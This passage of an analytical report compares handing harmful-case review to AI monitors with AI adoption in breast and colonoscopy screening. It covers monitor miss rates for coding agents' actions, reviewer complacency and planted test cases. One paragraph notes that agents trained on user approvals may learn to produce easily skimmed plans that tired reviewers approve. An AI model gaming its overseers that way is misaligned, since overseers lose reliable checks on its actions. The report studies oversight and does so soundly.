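Before people withdraw, the most important figure is the number of harmful cases that only they caught, because the organisation would miss such cases without them. In the coding study, that number was six of 1,053, and allowing for chance, the true share was probably no more than about 1.2%. This supports withdrawing average reviewers from checking for obvious dangers of this kind. In Stockholm, the number was 23 of 269 cancers, which is a much harder loss to accept even though the AI found 19 others.

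The organisation should also consider how severe those cases were, and wait long enough to learn of some of the cases that both reviewers missed. As with shadow mode, it needs to set the number of harmful cases and the acceptable loss beforehand.

A high rate of agreement is a poor reason to stop parallel running, because a low base rate inflates agreement just as it inflates accuracy. In the Danish data, the first and second radiologists agreed on 97.2% of screenings, but two reviewers could disagree about every cancer and still agree on 99.2% of screenings.

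Parallel running often ends early because it takes more work than either the old arrangement or the new one. In Stockholm, adding the AI to two radiologists increased the number of discussions by 46%, and Dembrower and colleagues noted that this arrangement does not address the shortage of radiologists. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the same shortage in Britain, where it threatens the practice of having two people read each mammogram. Ending the parallel run frees staff immediately, but the cancers that everyone missed may take years to appear.

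The Stockholm hospital later replaced one of its two human readers with the AI. In December 2024, Imaging Technology News (2024) reported results from a year of use, so the change probably came by the end of 2023, but the 23-month follow-up of the last women in the trial could not have finished until May 2024. The hospital had good evidence that one radiologist and the AI would find at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and it kept a person reading every mammogram. But it could not yet have known how many cancers all three readers in the trial had missed.

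For coding agents, a full parallel run would bring back every approval prompt that the AI monitor was supposed to remove. A company could instead have careful reviewers independently check a random tenth of the actions. If 100 harmful actions occur each month, this sample would include about ten of them, and collecting 300 would take two and a half years. Checking a larger share of the riskiest kinds of action would shorten the wait, but the company would then need to adjust for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall miss rate.

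## Attention and skill loss among the remaining human reviewers

In the earlier example of a partial handover, people's catch rate fell from 60% to 40% after an AI monitor took half their cases. Several things could cause this. Reviewers may look less carefully because they expect the monitor to be right, or look carefully and then follow its wrong advice. Harmful cases may become so rare in their queue that they stop expecting any. Reviewers may also lose skill through lack of practice. The right fix depends on the cause, since a refresher course will do little for reviewers who still have their skills but have stopped paying attention.

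### Automation complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, they had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice. Its catch rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

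After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing a routine's failures when its catch rate was constant than when it varied. But when checking the systems was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases.

The second result probably matters more for a handover, because organisations hand over review partly to free people for other work. A developer who writes code while an agent runs in another window has to divide attention much as the participants did. The experiment used 30-minute sessions on a simulator, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be over months of real work.

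Some reduction in checking is also reasonable. If an AI monitor has approved 1,000 cases and one of them is harmful, a person who spends a minute on each needs almost 17 hours to check them all, and may still miss the harmful one. Spending those hours on something else could well prevent more harm. Reduced checking becomes a problem when managers still count on the check, which creates a belief gap between the checking they assume and the checking that happens.

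Researchers call a broader version of this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The more a system automates, the better routine work goes and the worse people do when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). The idea rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the versions of each system by how much they automated. Degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand.

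The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. An AI monitor that recommends approval is choosing an action, so it is riskier than one that only highlights a suspicious line in a command.

The effect may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and reported that they did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. This dispute is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large among experienced reviewers as it is in the laboratory.

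### Following wrong advice

People can also look at a case and still get it wrong because the AI did, which is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

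| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got only 45.5% of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is rough because it comes from only five radiologists. The comparison also doesn't show how any of the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

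Overall accuracy figures would largely hide this difference between the groups. If the AI's suggestions were wrong only 5% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones about 80%. A hospital could easily conclude that either group would be adequate, even though the very experienced group is more than twice as good at catching the AI's mistakes.

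People don't always defer to AI. In the Stockholm trial, radiologists dismissed the AI's flags more readily than a colleague's. Timing may explain the difference from the BI-RADS experiment. In Stockholm, two radiologists had already read the mammogram without seeing the AI's result, while in the BI-RADS experiment, radiologists saw the suggestion before forming a view.

### When harmful cases become rare

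People miss more of what they're looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People who expect many cancers may also call more harmless cases suspicious, which would offset some of the benefit of the higher catch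 rate.

This makes it risky to estimate a human baseline from a test set full of harmful cases. It may also partly explain why Yan's participants, who saw overreach often, did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

An AI monitor can make harmful cases rarer or more common in the human queue, depending on which cases it removes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful and people catch 60% of the harmful cases they see. Some monitors clear the cases they classify as safe, while others block the cases they classify as harmful, and both kinds leave the rest to people.

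| | Cases people see | Harmful cases among them | Base rate in the queue | Harmful cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI monitor | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 40 |
| Monitor clears 8,000 cases, 10 of them harmful | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | 46 |
| Monitor blocks 180 cases, 80 of them harmful | 9,820 | 20 | 0.2% | 8 |

The clearing monitor leaves reviewers a queue in which harm is more than four times as common, which should help them. But they never see the ten harmful cases that the monitor cleared, so more harm gets through than before unless their catch rate rises from 60% to at least two-thirds.

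The blocking monitor makes harmful cases very rare in the human queue, and the 20 that remain are probably the hard ones, so people's catch rate may well collapse. But even if they caught none of the 20, half as much harm would get through as before. However, people still have to read 98% of the cases, so an organisation that is short of reviewers will usually prefer the clearing monitor.

The earlier example of a partial handover split cases at random, which left the base rate at 1% in both halves, so rarity couldn't explain the fall from 60% to 40%.

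### The argument that unused skill fades

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, set out the classic argument about skill loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. People need practice to stay good at a task, and automation takes that practice away. Yet they have to take over when something unusual is happening and the job requires more skill than normal.

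Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned the job by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. So a successful first year of a handover is weak evidence that the organisation will have competent reviewers in ten years. The most reliable systems may also need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

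Skill loss should persist after the AI is switched off, unlike errors caused by following its wrong advice. To test for it, researchers need to compare people's unaided work before and after they use AI. Most of the relevant evidence comes from colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure the share of adenomas the doctor finds, because nobody knows how many were missed.

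Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average.

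Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). With only sampling error considered, the fall could be between about 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was higher than their unaided rate at the time but no higher than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Across all examinations after the introduction, with and without AI, the rate was 24.0%. If exposure to AI caused the decline, this was a vulnerability window, because doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations after gaining a tool designed to increase detection.

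Budzyń and colleagues suggest that skill loss could also change how earlier trials should be interpreted. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, but this figure would exaggerate the benefit if exposure to AI had made the same doctors worse at unaided examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations in each trial had used AI.

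### How far to believe the Polish result

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Different patients or a busier schedule might have lowered detection with or without AI. The detection rate with AI was also below the original baseline, which fits this explanation quite well.

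The patients' ages can't explain much of the decline in adenoma detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the proportion of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to cause the whole decline. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. Differences the researchers couldn't measure are a more serious concern, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

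Zhou also points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. Recording it would have helped separate loss of skill from loss of effort. Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

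Even if the AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues discount other changes over time partly by arguing that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same argument, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas. It seems more plausible that, as the paper also suggests, doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

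A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres.

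| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's change from the first period to the last was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that using AI on other examinations in the same period may have caused the Polish decline, and that this effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill.

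The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28.3% to as low as roughly 23%. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that period.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a hospital that used AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, the unaided detection rate did not decline over time. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start kept a high rate without AI, and the others' rates did not change significantly.

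*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a published letter about the Japanese data, raises the separate worry that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The rate of invasive cancer found in examinations without AI was more than double the rate with it. The data did not come from a randomised trial, so the two groups could also have had different numbers of cancers to find.

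The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, and it names seasonal variation as another possible explanation for that study's result. The colonoscopy evidence makes a temporary drop in unaided performance plausible but gives little support to the idea that experienced doctors quickly lose their skills. None of it tests Bainbridge's longer-term worry about people who never learn to do the job by hand.

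AI may still be worthwhile even if doctors get worse at working without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, where AI devices significantly raised detection among doctors of every skill level. If a hospital always uses AI, a decline in unaided work matters mainly if the AI becomes unavailable.

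### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the judgement and attention they need to do it. They add that this could also affect how the agents behave. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, they may reward agents for confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

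The argument is plausible, but some of its evidence is only distantly related to reviewing AI agents. For example, Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt by citing users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how often reviewers catch problems. Their paper is more useful as a list of possible remedies, which they present as proposals to be tested.

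Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed test cases should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. These misses can mislead when each reviewer sees only a few test cases. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful cases will miss at least three out of five planted ones about 32% of the time by chance. To detect a fall in a team's catch rate from 60% to 40% with reasonable confidence, an organisation needs about 100 planted cases before the change and 100 after.

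Planted cases might also improve attention by making harmful cases less rare. Raising the base rate from 1% to 10% would take 1,000 planted cases for every 10,000 real ones, adding a tenth to the workload. In the tool-search experiment, a difference of that size roughly halved the miss rate. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, and they may raise more false alarms on real ones. The evidence for using planted cases as a measurement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve attention.

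Only indirect evidence supports rotating reviewers. In the flight simulation, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes and only when people had other tasks, which suggests keeping review periods short and free of other tasks. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. Neither study tested rotation, and rotating reviewers too often could keep them from learning a project well enough to notice when a command is out of place.

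Having people record a verdict before they see the AI's has better support. It keeps the AI's suggestion from shaping their first judgement, the stage at which the radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment seem to have been most vulnerable. It also gives the organisation a continuous record of how well people do unaided, so a decline shows up early. But people may still relax, as in any parallel run, or change a correct verdict after seeing the AI's. The method also removes most of the time savings, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

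The evidence for regular unaided practice is mixed. Bainbridge's argument supports such practice, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. Yet after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than most organisations would schedule, and their unaided detection rate fell. Either practice didn't protect their skill, or the fall had some other cause than lost skill. In Japan, where half the rooms had no AI, there was no decline. Practice probably matters more for people who are still learning and for rare emergencies, which even a full day of ordinary unaided work may not include. Simulated cases would be better practice for those emergencies.

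Some signs of declining attention are easy to monitor. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These measures can give early warning, but a faster reviewer may have become more skilled. Employers could also use the same data to watch their staff closely, and if managers set targets for review time, reviewers can meet them by leaving a case open on the screen.

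### Whether every human check is worth preserving

Preserving attention and skill takes time that people could spend on something else. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that human oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that people can stop overseeing AI altogether.

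AI monitors may already do some checks so much better than people that human review of them is no longer worth keeping. Anthropic's study of coding agents supports this claim for obviously dangerous commands, because people caught so little that the classifier missed. Rotation or training might help reviewers catch more, but they would have to improve a great deal to justify reading every command. Mitchell and colleagues come close to accepting the claim when they recommend automating checks that don't require judgement, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that do. The Stockholm trial showed that the claim is much weaker for breast screening.

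The remaining reason to keep the human check is as a fallback. In the earlier example, if the AI monitor were out of action for a month, reviewers who still caught 40% would stop 40 of the 100 harmful events. If that happened in one month out of 100, they would stop an average of 0.4 events a month. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 91% would stop one more event every month. If the reviewers could achieve that by studying the monitor's mistakes, it would be a better use of their time, unless a single month without protection could be catastrophic.

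To study the monitor's mistakes, people have to recheck a sample of cases without seeing its verdicts, which also gives them some regular practice at judging cases unaided. Random cases alone would give them little practice with harmful ones, so the sample should also include known harmful cases from the past.

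## Staged rollout: evidence from breast cancer screening

A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad step only if the organisation learns how each step went before it takes the next. Breast screening programmes have struggled with this, because a cancer missed under a new arrangement may not be found for two years or more. Several programmes moved ahead on weaker evidence that was available sooner. The later evidence is reassuring, though less so than some headlines suggested.

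### What a step consists of

For each step, the organisation has to decide five things in advance:

- The unit: which cases it hands over next. It can widen the AI monitor's share by type of case, by site or by risk band, for example starting with the cases that the monitor scores as least risky.
- The measure: the result by which it judges the step, such as the miss rate.
- The pass mark: the result that allows the next step.
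- The waiting time: how long the measure takes to become reliable.
- The stop rule: the result that halts the rollout or triggers a rollback straight away.

The unit of rollout affects what the organisation can learn. If it hands over one site at a time, the sites that haven't switched provide a comparison for a while. Handing over by risk band, lowest first, puts few harmful cases at stake early on, but with so few, a good early result is weak evidence about the riskier bands.

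A pass mark is often a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the organisation will accept in return for other benefits, such as less work. Suppose people let 100 harmful events through and the margin is 20%. The new arrangement passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the number it lets through is below 120. An estimate of 105 passes if the interval is 93 to 118, but fails if it is 85 to 130, because there is then too little data to rule out more than 120. An arrangement that is slightly worse than people can therefore pass.

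Small losses can add up in a staged rollout. If each of five steps is allowed to let through 10% more than the step before, the final arrangement could let through 61% more than the original without any step exceeding its limit. The organisation can avoid this by comparing every step with the original human baseline.

### Two steps in Copenhagen

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, offers women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists used to read each one. Before changing this, the region tested several arrangements on 114,421 screenings from 2014 and 2015 whose outcomes it knew, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* by Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme. Using AI as the only reader, set to match the radiologists' catch rate, would have raised false alarms from 2,107 to 5,825. In a mixed arrangement, AI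 alone cleared the lowest-risk mammograms, radiologists read most of the others, and women with the highest scores went straight to further tests. This arrangement caught 69.7% of cancers, compared with the radiologists' 70.8%, and produced a quarter fewer false alarms.

The region then introduced something more cautious than the arrangement it had simulated. It kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram and let only radiologists decide whom to recall for tests. The AI system, Transpara, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the score determined how many people looked:

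1. Until 17 November 2021, two radiologists read every mammogram.
2. From 18 November 2021, one senior radiologist read those scored 5 or lower. Two radiologists read the rest, with the AI's help.
3. From 3 May 2022, one radiologist read those scored 7 or lower.

Transpara's maker designed the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms receive each score. The first step therefore removed the second reader from roughly half the mammograms, and the second step from roughly 70%.

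In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the change with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it.

| Share of women screened | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Recalled for tests | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |

Radiologists also did 33.5% fewer readings. On these figures, the rollout improved every measure, which the region had not expected. Vejborg says the region aimed to reduce the workload while keeping quality stable.

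The two steps were only five and a half months apart. In that time the region could learn how many women it recalled and how many cancers it found, but very little about how many it missed. Its recall rate was 2.72% during the first step and 2.29% after the second. A falling recall rate can mean that radiologists are raising fewer false alarms or that they are overlooking more cancers. The detection rate helps to tell these apart, but it also depends on how many of the women had cancer.

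### What else changed in Denmark

The women screened with AI had gone a median of 993 days since their last mammogram, compared with 845 days for the women screened before AI was introduced. A longer gap gives cancers more time to grow large enough to see. If the number of visible cancers had risen in proportion to the gap, the detection rate would have risen from 0.70% to 0.82% even without AI.

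That assumption is too strong, since some cancers cause symptoms during a longer gap, so screening never detects them. Vejborg also compares women with similar gaps. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection was 0.64% before AI and 0.96% with it, a difference chance would rarely produce. But most women in the earlier group had waited less time than most women in the later one, so this comparison relies on less typical women from each group. AI probably helped, but the rise of 12 cancers per 10,000 women is not a reliable estimate of how much.

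The fall in recalls depends even more on the choice of baseline. The region recalled 3.09% of women in the year before AI, which was unusually high. In the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020, it had recalled 2.5%, almost exactly the rate it later reached with AI.

The region also changed two things on the same day. It removed a reader from the low-risk mammograms, and it gave radiologists AI assistance on the rest. Radiologists could have missed some cancers because of the first change and found a larger number because of the second, and the total detected would still have gone up. According to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*, Lauritzen's team planned to measure the separate effects later.

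The low-risk group offers a partial check. In 53,438 low-risk screenings up to the end of 2022, radiologists reading alone recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologists could look up but the AI could not. That comparison explains how the remaining human reader still caught cancers that the AI had rated unlikely. A second reader might have caught others.

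The region could have avoided much of this uncertainty by using the new arrangement on randomly chosen clinic days and the old one on the others. Both groups would then have had similar gaps and the same radiologists.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did randomise, assigning 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This went well beyond Denmark's second step, since only one radiologist read about 92% of the mammograms in the AI group.

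In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe an early safety check on the first 80,000 women in their trial. They expected standard reading to find 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and could have halted the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, and radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings with AI support. The researchers had preliminary results eight days after extracting the data.

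This stop rule was loose because the threshold was 40% below the normal detection rate and the check came after 80,000 of the planned 100,000 women had been screened. To catch problems sooner, the researchers also monitored the overall recall rate throughout, in case it dropped below the clinic's usual 2.1%.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, although other programmes hide them for fear of misleading readers. They expected the scores to make radiologists less suspicious of low-risk mammograms, reducing false alarms, and more suspicious of high-risk ones, reducing misses. The overall false-alarm rate did not change. The researchers still warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI reading if it proves safe.

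The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of the interval was just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial passed.

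The margin allowed up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for roughly 92,000 fewer readings. The actual result was probably much better than that. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" on the basis of 82 interval cancers against 93, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

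The catch rate is more favourable to AI, at 80.5% with it and 73.8% without, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were randomised and almost the same size, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. Most of the 76 would therefore probably not have been found within two years under standard reading. Some may be dangerous cancers found early enough to help, and others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial covered a single screening round, so it can't yet show how many were of each kind.

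### The wait for the slow measure

Interval cancers are the best evidence about misses, but they arrive late. The dates below show how much happened while the researchers waited.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | MASAI starts enrolling women |
| November 2021 | Denmark takes its first step |
| May 2022 | Denmark takes its second step |
| December 2022 | MASAI enrols its last women |
| June 2023 | A Stockholm hospital replaces one of its two readers with AI |
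| December 2024 | The last women in MASAI complete two years of follow-up |
| January 2026 | Gommers and colleagues publish the interval cancer result |

Two of the three years after the last enrolment were unavoidable because the cancers needed time to appear. Collecting, analysing and publishing the data took another 13 months. Denmark's result has taken longer. The team expected two-year follow-up data in November 2024, but Vejborg's 2026 account still lists interval cancers as the next result to report.

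Capio S:t Göran, the Stockholm hospital where the ScreenTrustCAD trial took place, has had one radiologist with AI read each mammogram since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023). The team published the trial three months later, well before its follow-up for missed cancers could have finished.

Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital made the change because its radiologists were working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. Since then, the recall rate has fallen by 26%, cancer detection has risen by 12.2%, and the queues and out-of-hours work have gone. These results are encouraging, but they come from another before-and-after comparison and don't include interval cancers.

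A rough calculation shows the possible effects of not waiting for the MASAI result. The hospital invites 80,000 women a year and 75–80% attend, so it screened about 160,000 between the change and that result. If one radiologist with AI found extra cancers at the same rate as in the hospital's own trial, the early change led to about 32 more cancers being found at screening. If it had instead raised interval cancers 20% above the MASAI control rate, the largest increase MASAI allowed, about 56 more women would have had an interval cancer before the result arrived. The trial data made the first outcome more likely but could not rule out the second.

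The hospital had other good reasons to make the change. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the hospital could have brought back the second reader if results had worsened. Waiting for MASAI would not have settled the decision, because MASAI tested a different AI system in a different role. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculated an average detection gain across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advised against using it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

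One reason to wait is that a higher detection rate doesn't guarantee fewer missed cancers. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers at screening but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. Moving early also removes the current comparison group. Once every woman gets the new arrangement, a hospital can compare its results only with those from earlier years, and it runs into the problems Denmark had.

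Waiting for the slow measure at every step would be impractical. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to test its margin. A hospital of Capio's size would take about a year and seven months to screen that many and two more years to follow them up, so three steps would take almost eleven years.

A more workable approach is to use fast measures to decide when to widen the rollout and the slow one to decide whether to reverse it, while keeping a random share of cases under the old arrangement. Each case in that share needs a second reader, and the share has to be large. If Capio kept a tenth of its screenings under two radiologists, there would be only about 11 interval cancers a year among them, far too few to detect a 20% change, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

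On balance, Capio's decision seems reasonable, mainly because a person still looked at every mammogram. Nicholls reports that attention is now shifting to the next step, AI reading alone, where no other reader would catch a cancer that the AI missed. The case for waiting for the slow measure is much stronger there.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Clinics in the United States widely adopted an earlier detection aid before researchers had established whether it helped patients. This software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram.

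Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared screening before and after clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). According to Lång and colleagues' summary, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, although this could have been chance. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never will. Detection of invasive cancers did not show a matching rise. Other studies found more false alarms and higher costs. A study led by Constance Lehman found that CAD had not improved accuracy despite decades of clinical use, according to an editorial by the radiologists Lee and Friedewald that is described in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

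A clinic that judged CAD by the number of cancers detected could have thought it was working. Newer AI systems show a milder version of the same pattern. In MASAI's safety check, detection of in situ cancers was 58% higher with AI, and detection of invasive cancers was 12% higher. In Denmark, the increases were 60% and 11%, respectively. Lee and Friedewald warn that the extra detections may therefore not lead to fewer interval cancers or better patient outcomes.

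The evidence for AI is already stronger than it ever was for CAD. Screening with AI detected more invasive cancers too, and Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers detected in the full MASAI trial were small and invasive. The randomised trial also measured interval cancers and found no sign of an increase. Because CAD failed, it makes sense to measure outcomes for AI, without assuming that AI will fail in the same way.

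### Britain's slower route

Britain has kept AI out of routine decisions in breast screening while it gathers evidence. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, objected in its 2022 evidence summary, *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, that no prospective study had compared a whole screening pathway with and without AI, and that nobody knew how human readers would behave when working with it. AuntMinnieEurope reported that an AI system tested by the breast screening unit in Derby and Burton recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did.

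A very large trial has now begun. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch on 23 November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years. The trial is called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), and Derby and Burton is one of its centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a public registry of trials, sets out three arrangements:

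- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and AI replaces the second reader.
- AI scores it first, and then one person reads the low-risk mammograms and two people read the high-risk ones.

Each of about 30 centres will use all three arrangements, with one chosen at random for each clinic day. This deals with the main weakness of the Danish comparison, because the same staff will work under each arrangement in the same months. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre may begin with a short period in which two people read the mammograms and can also see the AI's result. This parallel run would let the centre check the equipment and give staff some practice.

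The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. They set the recall limit with patient and public representatives, who may weigh an unnecessary recall differently from a hospital manager. The limit also protects the time savings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, estimates that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more of radiologists' time than replacing one of the two readers with AI would save.

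EDITH will not remove the feedback delay, because its main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. British women are screened every three years, so if recruitment ends in late 2029, the cancers missed in the last women recruited will not be fully known until late 2032. Even then, the records may be incomplete. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local screening databases can lack some interval cancers, and its researchers had to add known cases to match national rates.

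The screening service will probably have to decide on a national rollout in the years between those two analyses. It will have much better evidence than Denmark or Capio had, but still not the slow measure. The trial's researchers are also designing a way to monitor AI after such a rollout. Meanwhile, the staff shortage continues. In *"Real potential but not a quick fix"*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

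### When the software changes

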